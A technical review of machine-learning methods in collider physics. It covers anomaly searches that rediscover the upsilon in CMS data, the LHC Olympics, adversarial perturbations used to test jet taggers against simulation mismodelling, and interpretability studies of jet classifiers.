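The upsilon is a meson made of a bottom quark and its antiquark. Its three main forms have masses around 10 GeV, and each decays into a muon and an antimuon about 2% of the time. In public CMS data from 2016, the upsilons appear as an excess with a significance of 28σ. Gambhir, Mastandrea and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Unisolated Upsilons with Anomaly Detection in CMS Open Data*, made them hard to detect by keeping only muons for which the transverse momentum of the other particles nearby exceeded 55% of the muon's own. This reduced the significance to 1.6σ.

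The window covered masses from 9 to 10.6 GeV, with sidebands from 5 to 9 and from 10.6 to 16 GeV. The team used CATHODE, a refinement of classification without labels. A generative network learns from the sidebands how the other properties of an event vary with mass, and produces artificial background events for the window. Boosted decision trees then learn to distinguish the artificial events from the real ones in the window. If the artificial background is accurate, the two samples differ only in the upsilons among the real events.

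The decision trees used the transverse momentum of the muon pair and how far each muon's track passed from the collision point. The analysis required no simulation of the signal or the background.

| Method | Significance of the upsilons |
|---|---|
| Mass distribution alone | 1.6σ |
| Best threshold on a single quantity | 4.1σ |
| Best combination of thresholds on momentum and track distance | 5.5σ |
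| Best threshold on the classifier's score | 5.7σ |
| Events weighted by the learned likelihood ratio | 6.4σ |

The classifier mainly selected muons whose tracks passed very close to the collision point. This makes physical sense because upsilons decay almost immediately, while much of the background comes from longer-lived hadrons that decay in flight.

The 5.5σ result shows that simple thresholds can do nearly as well as a threshold on the classifier's score. But the team chose those thresholds after seeing which events the classifier scored highly, and picked the best of 100 combinations without correcting for the number tried. The classifier's advantage is that it found a good selection without that guidance.

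The team tested the method on background alone by using pairs of muons with the same electric charge, which an upsilon cannot produce. No threshold gave an excess above 2.4σ, and the weighted analysis gave 1.6σ. A classifier trained on the opposite-charge events did not create a peak in the same-charge events either. The team also ran 1,000 artificial experiments without a signal, and the results followed the expected distribution up to at least 3σ. A thousand experiments are too few to test the calibration much beyond 3σ, so the calibration at 6.4σ is an extrapolation.

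### EveNet

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis*, repeated the search with EveNet, a large network they had pretrained on 500 million simulated collisions. During pretraining, EveNet learned to fill in missing parts of events and to identify the process that produced them. They then trained it further on 10,640 real sideband events to generate the artificial background in place of CATHODE's smaller network.

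EveNet generates the energy, direction and track distance of each muon. These values do not always combine to give the intended mass, so the team adjusted the muons' energies and momenta. A separate set of decision trees then compared the artificial events with 1,692 real ones in the window.

| Version of EveNet | Average adjustment | Median significance |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 74.4% | 1.5σ |
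| Pretrained to fill in missing parts only | 13.3% | 7.4σ |
| Fully pretrained | 11.6% | 7.6σ |

The same-charge tests gave results compatible with zero. Pretraining clearly helped, since the three versions had the same design and went through the same analysis. Without it, EveNet did far worse than the small network in the earlier study, probably because 10,640 events are too few to train such a large model from scratch.

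The improvement from 6.4σ to 7.6σ is harder to attribute to EveNet. Hsu and colleagues gave their decision trees different quantities, including the muons' directions and the total transverse momentum of the jets, and this difference may account for some of the gain. The stated uncertainty of 0.4σ covers retraining and variation in the artificial background, but every repetition used the same real events, so a new set of collisions could change the significance by more than 0.4σ.

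EveNet also brings simulation back into a method that had worked without it. Training on the real sidebands should correct some of the simulator's errors, and the same-charge tests would probably reveal a large false peak. Hsu and colleagues say they have not yet systematically tested how the model performs when simulation and data differ substantially.

### Hidden signals in the LHC Olympics

Everyone who worked on the upsilon studies knew where the peak was, an advantage that the LHC Olympics removed. The organisers released a practice dataset with a known signal, then three "black boxes" of about a million simulated events each. Contestants had to say whether each box contained a new particle and, if so, describe it.

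| | What the box contained | What contestants reported before the answer was public |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 834 events from a particle of 3.82 TeV, which decayed as in the practice data | Four of nine entries gave a mass within 0.2 TeV or within their stated error |
| Box 2 | No signal | Four entries claimed particles, at 4.2, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 TeV; one reported no signal |
| Box 3 | 3,200 events from a particle of 4.2 TeV with two kinds of decay | Four entries claimed a particle but described it wrongly; one reported no signal |

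Only one entry for Box 1 got both the mass and the other properties of the signal right. Another entry with the right mass used an ordinary classifier trained on the practice signal, but its author later wrote that the classifier had possibly not identified any real signal events. A manual search of the same box flagged a bump in the background that was an artefact of an unusual setting in the simulator, Pythia.

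Box 2 contained only background, but four of the five entries claimed a signal. Five entries are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but well-calibrated methods would be very unlikely to produce four false claims. Kasieczka and colleagues point out that the claims were at high masses, where events are few and fluctuations are easy to misread.

The organisers deliberately made Box 3 difficult by choosing the numbers of events so that neither kind of decay would give a significant excess alone. They suspect that some methods were also too closely tuned to the practice signal.

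After the organisers revealed the contents of Box 1, several more teams reported finding its signal. One used the jet-pair search described above and obtained a 5σ excess at 3.5 TeV, with no significant excess in Box 2. The team says it made no changes based on knowledge of the signal. But an earlier version of its method discarded jets with masses above 500 GeV to prevent false peaks, and the team acknowledges that this would have missed the signal in Box 1, which included a particle with a mass of 732 GeV.

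### How much a rediscovery proves

Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge making a similar choice: they selected their three quantities partly because these worked well for finding the upsilon, and partly because some other combinations produced false peaks. The clean same-charge result is therefore at least partly due to how they chose the quantities.

Chance alone is still a poor explanation for the peak. A significance of 6.4σ corresponds to a probability of about 8 in 100 billion. Even if the team had tried 1,000 combinations, multiplying the probability by 1,000 would leave about 5.2σ. Since upsilons are known to exist, the important question is how well the method would find an unfamiliar particle, and the tuned significance probably overstates this. A physicist looking for an unknown particle could not choose the inputs by how well they reveal it, or place the window around its mass. Searching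 many windows would also make a chance excess more likely.

The upsilon may be an easier target in other ways. It decays into two muons, which detectors measure well, and three quantities were enough to find it. CMS had no such example for its search for particles that decay into two unusual jets, so it used pairs of fast top quarks instead. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025), the collaboration's account of the test, reports that a classifier trained without labels separated top jets from others almost as well as one trained with labels. However, the test supports only the idea behind the classifier, not the complete search, because top pairs do not form a peak at one mass and CMS had to change both the training and the final fit.

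Success on one signal is also weak evidence of success on others, as Box 3 showed. CMS therefore injected about 20 kinds of simulated signal, whose jets had between two and six cores. According to Amram and colleagues, CMS's methods raised the significance by up to a factor of six over a search without the classifiers. For several signals, none of the methods improved the significance. In *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, the CMS Collaboration (2024) found no significant excess in the real data, but this is only weak evidence against particles of the kinds its methods missed.

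Testing more signals cannot remove this limit entirely. Amram and colleagues cite a proof that no statistical test can be sensitive to every possible deviation. The philosopher King (2024) argues in *Deep Learning and Model Independence* that independence from theories of new particles comes in degrees, because physicists still use such theories to compare and optimise their methods. A search tuned on 20 signals may do worse on a 21st. To measure this, Amram and colleagues suggest that outsiders choose additional test signals and keep them hidden until the method is final. They admit this may be hard to arrange within a large collaboration.

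### How ATLAS tested its search before looking

In *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) used background-only tests to decide which parts of a search to trust. Like CMS, it looked for particles that decay into two jets. It estimated the background in each mass window both by correcting simulated events and by transforming real events from the sidebands.

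ATLAS ran the search on three kinds of background sample. One contained real events in which the two jets were far apart in angle along the beam, where the particles it sought should be rare. Another was simulated. For the third, ATLAS trained a generative network on a small random fraction of the real events in the signal region, and the network produced full-sized artificial datasets. Taking a small fraction hides a weak signal because significance grows with the square root of the amount of data. If ATLAS kept 10% of the events, for instance, a 3σ excess would shrink to about 0.9σ. To check this, the collaboration injected a signal into the events with widely separated jets, and the excess did not appear in the artificial data.

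A mass window passed if the median significance and the spread of the significances were both below 1σ on every kind of sample. The lowest of the eight windows failed, so ATLAS dropped it. In the other seven, ATLAS subtracted any average bias measured, up to 0.5σ. These tests can detect a systematic tendency to produce excesses, but ten artificial datasets are too few to show how often a false 3σ excess would occur.

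ATLAS also injected about 20 kinds of signal, each large enough to produce a 3σ excess in an ideal search that used the mass alone. For most of them, but not all, the search found an excess above 3σ, so the classifier had added useful information in those cases.

In the real data, the largest excess was only 1.26σ. One window had a deficit of nearly 3σ, which had not appeared in the background tests. ATLAS tried many combinations of windows, inputs and thresholds, so the deficit could be a fluctuation, but the test samples may also have missed some feature of the real background. The deficit made some of the published limits stricter.

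### Confirming an anomaly

If a search finds an excess, physicists must work out what caused it. CMS practised this on its top-quark test by shuffling one input at a time among events and measuring how much the anomaly score changed. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the most important inputs were the jet's mass, its bottom-quark score and a measure of whether it had three cores. The most anomalous jets had masses near 173 GeV, a bottom quark and three cores, as expected for jets from top quarks.

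Physicists could then design a search for those properties, but running it on the same data would not give a valid significance, because they would have chosen the target after seeing the excess. Amram and colleagues recommend setting aside 20% to 50% of the data beforehand if no new data will arrive. Expected significance grows as the square root of the amount of data, so a targeted search twice as sensitive as the anomaly search would have the same expected significance on a reserved 20% (2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89) as the anomaly search has on the other 80% (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). A real particle should then produce a similarly significant excess in the reserved data, while a chance fluctuation should not.

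## Small changes to simulated events that the usual comparisons miss

Physicists usually compare simulated events with real ones one variable at a time, and sometimes compare correlations between pairs of variables, whether they are injecting simulated signals into an anomaly search or training a tagger on simulated jets. A neural network may use hundreds of variables together, so it can depend on a pattern that these comparisons would miss.

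### Three variables that agree in pairs

Suppose physicists record each jet's mass, width and number of particles only as low or high. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Properties that are high | Simulated signal | Real signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 12.5% |
| Mass only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Width only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Number of particles only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Mass and width | 25% | 12.5% |
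| Mass and number of particles | 25% | 12.5% |
| Width and number of particles | 25% | 12.5% |
| All three | 0% | 12.5% |

Each property is high in half the jets of both samples. Each pair of properties also has the same distribution in both. For example, mass and width are both high in 25% of simulated jets and in 12.5% + 12.5% = 25% of real ones. But simulated signal jets always have an even number of high properties, and only half of the real ones do.

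Suppose background jets are spread evenly over the eight rows, both in simulation and in reality. A classifier that accepts jets with an even number of high properties keeps all of the simulated signal and half of the simulated background. On real jets, it keeps half of the signal and half of the background, so it can't help separate them.

Comparing the classifier's scores on real and simulated signal would reveal the problem, but physicists often have no real signal events. In a control region full of background events, the scores for real and simulated data would still agree.

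With three variables, physicists could check all eight combinations, but 200 variables form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three, and the pattern might involve more than three variables. No simulator is likely to be as wrong as the one in this example, so physicists need to know how much harm a small, realistic error could do.

### A worst case for two jet taggers

In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) studied this problem using adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, computed to change a classifier's answer. AI safety researchers had found that such changes can ruin an image classifier's performance while the pictures still look the same to a person.

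The task was to separate jets of fast Z bosons from ordinary jets in events generated with Pythia and a fast detector simulation. One network received four designed quantities: the jet's transverse momentum, direction and mass, and a measure of whether it has two cores. Its AUC was 0.79. The other, a particle flow network, received the momentum and direction of up to 64 of the jet's constituents, about 200 numbers, and had an AUC of 0.88. At the best threshold, the first network multiplied the significance of a search by about 1.5 and the second by about 2.5.

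For the first trial, Nachman and Shimmin used the fast gradient sign method. It changes each input x_i to

$$x_i' = x_i + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

where L is the classifier's error on that jet and ε is a small step. Every input moves by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the error.

Many small changes to a classifier's inputs can add up to a large change in its score. If the score were the sum of 200 inputs, moving each by 0.01 in the worst direction would change it by 2, while choosing each direction at random would typically change it by only about 0.14, because most of the changes would cancel.

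Nachman and Shimmin altered only the signal jets, taking ten steps that changed each constituent's momentum by at most about 1% and its angles by at most 0.01. Both networks lost about 30% of the significance they had provided. For the network with four quantities, the best threshold also moved, so physicists who kept the old threshold would have done worse than with no classifier.

The first trial did not require the usual plots to agree. For the second trial, Nachman and Shimmin trained another network to alter both signal and background jets by up to about 2%. They rewarded it for making signal jets look like background to the classifier, and penalised it for changing the mass, momentum or classifier score of background jets. The trained network applies a single rule to every jet, so it is more like a faulty detector model than a set of changes tailored to each jet.

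They then treated the altered jets as real data and compared them with the original simulation in a control region. They measured the disagreement with χ², the sum of squared differences in units of the expected error. If the differences are due to chance, χ² should roughly equal the number of degrees of freedom. It was 14.7 for the score (14 degrees of freedom), 25.0 for the momentum (40) and 37.8 for the mass (40). Physicists would have seen nothing wrong, but for the network that used constituents, the significance of a signal was about 25% lower than expected. Making up the difference would take about 1.8 times as much data.

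The network with four quantities lost only about 15%, partly because of the test's design. That network relies heavily on the jet's mass, which the rule had to leave nearly unchanged for background jets. A more informative test stopped the larger network's training when it was only as good as the smaller one, and the alterations then hardly affected it. The information that improved it later in training was apparently also the most fragile, although Nachman and Shimmin found exceptions that depended on the network's random starting point.

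### CONSERVAttack

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, built the usual comparisons directly into their method, CONSERVAttack. They published it in March 2026. It has two constraints, and both apply to the whole dataset instead of to single events. The first limits the change in the distribution of each variable, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. The second limits the change in the table C of correlation coefficients between variables:

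$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert C_{\text{before}}\rVert},$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For each variable of each event, the program calculates which direction would increase the classifier's error and tries changes of several sizes in that direction. It keeps the change that disturbs the distributions and correlations least, or makes no change if every option disturbs them too much. It goes through the data ten times and normally stops changing an event once the classifier's decision about it has changed.

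Bechtle and colleagues made such changes to simulated Higgs events from a public competition, each described by 30 quantities. Over ten runs, each with a newly trained network, an average of 89% of decisions changed. In a second task, which used 87 numbers per jet to distinguish jets in top-quark events from jets in events with two W bosons, 67.5% of decisions changed.

The researchers judged mostly by eye whether the distributions and correlations still agreed, and acknowledged that their two measures have no fixed threshold for statistical significance. For the jets, Δ averaged 0.182, so a typical correlation coefficient changed by about 0.02 or more. The statistical error on a coefficient is about 0.01 with 10,000 events and 0.003 with 100,000. Physicists with a large sample could therefore detect many of these changes by comparing the coefficients numerically.

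In a simpler example with two variables, the signal events form a round cluster and the background forms a ring around it. The variables are uncorrelated in both classes, although they are not independent in the ring. CONSERVAttack moved many background events from the ring into the centre, but changed only 35% of decisions and visibly distorted the distributions. With only two variables, it had too little freedom to hide the changes by spreading them thinly.

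Bechtle and colleagues also tried replacing the ordinary correlation with distance correlation, which is zero only if two variables are independent. This stricter constraint noticeably reduced the share of changed decisions. The calculation was so slow that they could use only a few thousand events.

Another variant constrained the Higgs events only in a control region and allowed any change elsewhere. Nearly 80% of all decisions changed, including nearly 100% of those outside the control region. The second figure is weak evidence about the network, since any classifier will fail if its inputs can change without limit.

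### Defences and a check on real data

Bechtle and colleagues tested two defences. A simulator error would not be fitted to one network's internal parameters, so to make the test more realistic, they took altered events prepared for one copy of a network and gave them to other copies trained from different random starting points. For the Higgs task, about 70% of decisions still changed.

The first defence was to add altered events to the training data with their correct labels and retrain the classifier. This reduced the share of changed decisions to about 20% on average over the rounds of retraining, or 15% when using the best round each time. The second was to train a separate detector network to identify and remove altered events. Only 5% to 8% of the altered events then both passed the detector and changed the classifier's decision.

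The altered events passed comparisons of single variables and correlations, but the detector, which used all the variables together, could still distinguish most of them from the originals. A second network like the one that checked ATLAS's likelihood ratios could therefore reveal this kind of mismodelling wherever physicists have real events to compare with the simulation.

Bechtle and colleagues applied the jet detector to real CMS collisions from 2012, which were not used in its training. At strict settings it classified about 80% of real events as unaltered, almost the same share as for simulated events, though the result varied more between copies of the detector. This is mildly reassuring, because if the simulation had errors like those CONSERVAttack produces, real events might look unusual to the detector. But the detector was trained to recognise only one kind of alteration, and real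 data could differ from simulation in other ways.

### Limiting how far each event can move

CONSERVAttack does not ask whether a change to an individual event is physically plausible. An earlier method, which Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, developed with some of the same researchers, weighs each change against the measurement uncertainty. It looks for the altered event that minimises

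$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i'-x_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 + s(x')^2,$$

where σ_i is the uncertainty on input i and s is the score for the class the network originally chose. If changing the decision would require implausibly large shifts, the cheapest solution is to leave it as it is.

Physicists applied MiniFool to IceCube, a neutrino detector made of 5,160 light sensors in the ice at the South Pole. In 2024 IceCube reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, with an expected background of 0.5. With an assumed uncertainty of 10% on each recorded light signal, MiniFool changed the network's decision for one of the seven. Changing the decision for the other six required an uncertainty about ten times as large, which measurements of the detector exclude. In simulation, events that the network had wrongly called tau neutrinos were usually easy to change, and true tau neutrinos were not.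 The candidate that changed at 10% may therefore be background. With 0.5 background events expected, the chance of at least one is about 39%.

MiniFool can still shift every event in the same direction, which would show up in ordinary plots. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (May 2026), Flek, Jungs and colleagues added constraints to prevent this. They allowed each input to move by at most three times its assumed uncertainty. For most tasks, that uncertainty was 2% for momenta and 0.1% for angles. They also penalised changes to the distribution of any variable and favoured shifts that scattered evenly around zero, like random measurement errors.

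Under these constraints, only 2% to 3% of decisions changed in each of three simulated tasks. The table gives the signal efficiency at a fixed background rejection, except for the sets of simple thresholds, each of which has a single efficiency.

| Task | Network's AUC | Network's signal efficiency | Efficiency of simple thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 0.842 → 0.815 | 60.0% → 58.0% | 39.4% → 39.4% |
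| Quark jets or gluon jets | 0.704 → 0.692 | 79.4% → 78.1% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Missing momentum above or below 60 GeV | 0.668 → 0.658 | 49.0% → 48.0% | 40.5% → 40.1% |

For the top-quark task, a second classifier could not distinguish altered events from the originals (AUC 0.495), though it was no larger than the network under test.

The smallest network, which identified top-quark pairs, lost the most. Flek and colleagues suggest that this network depends on a few important quantities, while the larger networks base their decisions on many tracks. That may be right, but the three networks had different tasks and inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. In Nachman and Shimmin's second trial, the network with many inputs was more fragile.

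### Why 89% and 2% can both be right

Suppose a classifier accepts events whose leading jet has a momentum above 60 GeV. If the momentum has an uncertainty of 2% and may shift by up to three times that, a jet of 62 GeV can drop below the threshold, but a jet of 100 GeV can drop only to 94 GeV. Only events close to the threshold can change class. Flek and colleagues found that most of the events that changed class in their data were close to it.

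CONSERVAttack has no such limit. It could lower a jet's momentum from 100 to 50 GeV in one event if it also raised another jet's from 50 to 100 GeV in a second event. The distribution of momenta would not change, but the classifier would change its decision about both events.

The large percentage therefore shows how much the usual comparisons fail to rule out, and the small one how much remains when each event must also stay within its measurement errors. The datasets also differ, but this probably matters less than the constraints. Both studies included a task with top-quark pairs and W pairs, where the results were 67.5% and 2% to 3%.

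The smaller figure is more relevant to a measurement, but it could be too low because real calibration errors are often not random. If a detector's energy scale is wrong by 1%, every jet shifts in the same direction, and the May study was designed to discourage such shifts. Physicists already vary the energy scale when they estimate uncertainties, so they would normally cover that error. The study's limits also apply only to the measurement of particles, not to mistakes in the parton shower or hadronisation, which were the largest source of uncertainty for ATLAS's top taggers.

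### Whether a worst case is useful

Real deviations from simulation are not chosen to fool a network, unlike the entries of contestants who tried to pass LHCb's tests. In the sum of 200 inputs, random errors had about a fourteenth of the effect of errors in the worst directions. The worst case could therefore greatly overestimate the real error, and an experiment that added it to its uncertainties might lose most of the benefit of using a network.

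The objection is strong, but a simulation's errors and a network's behaviour are not independent. A network can learn simulator artefacts in training, so it may be especially sensitive to some of the simulator's mistakes, even though nobody designed those mistakes to mislead it.

Nachman and Shimmin accept that no "demon" alters events on their way to the detector, but argue that the worst case is still informative, because physicists can ignore an unknown error if even its worst version would do little harm. If the worst case is serious, it sets only an upper limit on the real error, possibly a weak one, but it gives physicists a reason to examine the network more closely.

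Nobody can be sure of having found the worst case, and Nachman and Shimmin acknowledge that a different method might find more damaging changes. Their method could not add particles to a jet or split one particle into two, which are among the hardest things to simulate. A network that survives one method has therefore passed a useful test, but the result is not a strict upper limit on its error.

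Bechtle and colleagues propose that physicists doing an analysis generate altered events, train a detector to remove them, and see how many of the classifier's decisions still change. If the remaining effect is no larger than the known uncertainties, and the detector flags the same share of real and simulated events, they don't need to add another uncertainty. Otherwise they should look for an overlooked source of error and, if they find none, consider adding an uncertainty.

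This proposal is most convincing as a prompt to look again. Turning the share of changed decisions into an uncertainty is harder to justify, because that share does not measure the error in the final result. For example, if 5% of signal events drop out of a selection and an equal number of background events enter it, the total count does not change. The error also depends on how much of the problem physicists have already corrected with scale factors from real events.

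Flek and colleagues instead measure the change in efficiency, which relates more directly to a measured result. They describe it as a conservative estimate and not "a guaranteed bias in nature". The drop in efficiency from 60.0% to 58.0% for top-quark pairs would make a measured rate about 3% too low. Physicists could correct this with a scale factor if the process has plenty of real examples. If they are searching for a particle nobody has observed, they could add 3% to the uncertainty, which would hardly weaken most searches.

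### Training taggers on altered jets

Physicists can also make a tagger more robust by training it on altered events. They alter the training jets in ways that increase the network's error, keep the correct labels, and recompute the alterations as the network changes. This is called adversarial training, a name also used for a different method that pushes a network to give Pythia and Herwig jets similar scores.

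Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, used 11.5 million simulated bottom, charm and light jets to test how small changes to the inputs affect a jet classifier. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then altered the test jets with the fast gradient sign method. The distributions of the inputs barely changed, but the AUC for separating bottom from light jets fell from 0.946 to 0.883. At a mistag rate of 1%, the efficiency fell from 73% to 60%. If real jets differed from simulated ones in this way, the scale factor (efficiency in data divided by efficiency in simulation) would be 0.82.

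As Stein and colleagues trained the ordinary network longer, it improved on unaltered jets but got worse on altered ones. A network trained on altered jets performed almost identically to the ordinary one on unaltered jets and lost much less performance on altered ones. For separating charm from light jets, its performance fell by 8.2% instead of 21%, even though the researchers computed the most damaging changes separately for each network.

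Stein and colleagues also looked at how the alterations affected the distance by which a track misses the collision point. This distance tends to be larger and positive in bottom jets. To confuse the ordinary network, the method raised it in light jets and lowered it in bottom jets, reversing the real difference. For the other network, the method raised and lowered it about equally often. Stein and colleagues think this network's error changes little around each training jet, so no direction of change is much worse than another.

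The training and the test used the same kind of alteration, so some improvement was to be expected. Whether it helps with real jets depends on the assumption, which Stein and colleagues state openly, that such alterations resemble the differences between simulation and data.

Stein (2023), in *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, checked this on CMS data from 2017. She trained two versions of a Particle Transformer, one of them on altered jets, and compared their scores on real and simulated jets in events chosen to contain mostly light jets. The scores on simulated jets matched those on real jets much better for the version trained on altered jets, while the two versions performed similarly in simulation. The comparison included only statistical uncertainties. *HHH Whitepaper* (2024) reports a similar improvement for DeepJet, an older CMS tagger, in events where two muons come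 from a Z boson.

These are the most useful results on adversarial training so far, because neither network had trained on the real jets. However, they mainly concern light jets, which are background for a bottom-jet tagger. Better agreement for light jets does not show that the simulated efficiency for bottom jets is also closer to the real one.

CMS has since adopted the method for its main taggers. CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares five of them on simulated top-quark events:

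| Tagger | Trained on altered jets | Bottom-jet efficiency at 1% mistag rate | At 0.1% mistag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | No | 82.8% | 66.7% |
| RobustParT | Yes | 81.7% | 68.7% |
| ParticleNet | No | 85.8% | 70.6% |
| UParT, first version | Yes | 85.4% | 71.8% |
| UParT, second version | Yes | 85.9% | 73.4% |

RobustParT did slightly worse than DeepJet at the looser threshold despite its newer design, possibly because of its training. The second version of UParT has the highest efficiency at both thresholds, so a tagger trained this way can still be the best available. It has nearly three times as many parameters as the first version and was trained on twice as many jets, so the table doesn't show how well it would have done without the altered jets. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026) describes UParT as the collaboration's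 best tagger for bottom and charm jets.

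## What a network that passes the tests has learned

CMS judges its taggers, including the ones it trained on altered jets, by their scores. But two networks can perform equally well while using different information, and the difference may matter only when physicists apply them to unfamiliar events. Researchers have tried to find out what information a network uses by replacing the network with known physical quantities, examining the numbers inside it, and retraining it on a related problem.

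### Translating a jet tagger into known quantities

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, tried to replace a jet tagger with a few quantities that physicists understand. The tagger was a convolutional network, a type designed for images. It used 32-by-32-cell pictures of simulated jets to distinguish jets produced by fast W bosons from ordinary jets. Its AUC was 0.9531. A smaller network reached 0.9504 with only six standard quantities: the jet's mass and five measures of its internal structure, such as whether it has two cores. The difference is small but about nine times its statistical error.

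To find out what the six quantities lacked, Faucett and colleagues compared the two networks' decisions. They picked random pairs of one signal jet and one background jet and checked whether both networks ranked each pair in the same order, correctly or not. The probability that the networks agree is the average decision ordering (ADO), which is 1 for identical rankings and 0.5 for unrelated ones.

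They then searched 7,545 candidate quantities called energy flow polynomials. Each multiplies the momentum shares of one or more cells by angular distances between them, with various powers, and adds up the products over all combinations of cells. The search has four steps:

1. Train a small network on the quantities chosen so far.
2. Collect the pairs of jets that this network and the image network rank differently.
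3. Find the candidate that agrees best with the image network on those pairs.
4. Add it to the inputs and repeat.

Starting from the six standard quantities, the first search chose

$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} (z_a z_b z_c z_d)^2\,(\theta_{ad}\,\theta_{ac}\,\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{bc})^{1/2},$$

where z_a is cell a's share of the jet's transverse momentum and θ_ab is the distance between cells a and b. A term is zero unless a, b and c are three different cells, so a jet with just two very narrow cores gives a value close to zero. This makes physical sense, because a W boson decays into two quarks. Squaring the momentum shares gives energetic particles more weight.

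| Inputs | AUC | ADO with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard quantities | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| The same six and the new quantity | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Momentum, mass and seven quantities from a second search | 0.9528 | 0.974 |
| Momentum, mass and 486 candidates | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Picture of the jet | 0.9531 | 1 |

The new quantity closed the gap in AUC, but the small network disagreed with the image network on about 2.9% of pairs with or without it. With the new quantity, each network ranks about 4.7% of pairs wrongly, and they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Both are therefore wrong on about 3.3% of pairs, and each is wrong alone on about 1.4%, or roughly 30% of its mistakes.

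Faucett and colleagues conclude that the image network uses some information that the seven quantities do not capture. Part of the disagreement may be due to chance, because two copies of the same network trained from different starting points would also disagree on some pairs.

The search also does not give a unique answer. Counting the jet's constituents worked almost as well as the winning formula, with an AUC of 0.9525 when added to the six. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the formula describes W jets better, while the count describes the background better, since gluon jets contain more particles. A physicist worried about mismodelling would want to know which one the image network resembles more. The formula depends mostly on energetic particles, but the count gives soft particles the same weight, and simulators disagree about how many soft particles a jet contains.

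Neither quantity is infrared and collinear safe. One candidate in five was safe, but the best of these ranked 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507. The second search, which started from just the jet's momentum and mass, did not select a safe quantity until its fourth step. It reached the same AUC without the standard measures of two-core structure.

This translation is useful because seven quantities are much easier to compare with real data than 1,024 cells. Physicists still have to make the comparison, because if the image network had learned a simulator artefact, as classifiers did in the LHCb contest, the search might have found a quantity that measures the artefact.

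### Inside a jet transformer

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) examined the internal workings of a small Particle Transformer that separates top jets from ordinary jets. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each particle and updates it in several layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which mix information between particles and give some pairs more weight than others. This network had 16 heads in four layers and an AUC of 0.979.

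When Rai and Ganguly switched off all but six heads, the AUC was 0.953, or 97.3% of the original value. That percentage makes the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The share of wrongly ranked pairs more than doubled, from 2.1% to 4.7%. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well as the chosen set, so roughly 300 of the 8,008 possible sets may be as good.

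Rai and Ganguly also used linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. They fitted the weights to reproduce a known quantity on some jets, then tested the probe on other jets by measuring R², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe predicts.

| Quantity | R² before the first attention layer | Highest R² in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | 0.86 | 0.97 |
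| C₂, a measure of two-core structure | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| N₃, a measure of three-core structure | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| τ₃₂, another measure of three-core structure | 0.31 | 0.58 |

A top quark decays into three quarks, two of which come from a W boson. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the network mainly learned to recognise the W boson, which is easier than recognising the three-core structure of the whole decay.

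The probes support this only weakly. Two-core structure was already much easier to read before the first attention layer, so its high R² may partly reflect that it is simpler to calculate. In four of the six heads, the difference in attention between top jets and ordinary jets was related more to three-core structure than to two-core structure, which seems to suggest the opposite. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the heads use three-core structure to select particles but pass on mostly two-core information. That would explain both results, but other explanations might too.

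The result of such an analysis also depends on how researchers read the network's internal numbers. When Rai and Ganguly applied the network's own final stage to the fourth layer's output, the AUC was 0.11, far worse than guessing. A new probe fitted to the same output reached 0.977. The output already contained the information, but a later layer had to convert it into a form the final stage could use.

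In *Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?*, Legge, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this type of tagger's attention weights, which are often close to 0 or 1. They found that the tagger can pick out the electron or muon in a top-quark decay even when its inputs don't include each particle's type.

### What a correlation shows

A high R² shows that someone could calculate a quantity from the network's internal numbers, but not that the network's score depends on that quantity.

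Suppose a W boson decays into two quarks of equal momentum. The jet's mass is then about pθ/2, where p is the jet's momentum and θ is the angle between the quarks. Rai and Ganguly used only jets with momenta between 550 and 650 GeV, so for such two-quark jets the mass is almost proportional to the angle. A probe could therefore recover the mass almost perfectly from a network that had computed only the angle.

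At 600 GeV, the quarks from an 80 GeV W boson are about 0.27 apart, and a network could learn to accept jets with that angle. At 1,200 GeV, they are 0.13 apart, so the network would reject W jets that a network using the mass would accept.

A stronger test is to remove the quantity and see whether the network fails. Chang and colleagues did this in a simulated search for a heavy new particle, which the philosophers Boge and de Regt describe in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*. Chang's team weighted the events so that the mass had a flat distribution and no longer distinguished signal from background. Other distributions changed only slightly, but a network that had separated the two classes very well now failed.

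The network's success therefore depended on information about the mass, although the mass was not one of its inputs. This does not prove that the network calculated the mass, because the weighting also stops anything closely related to the mass from being useful. In the W-boson example, flattening the mass distribution would make the angle useless as well.

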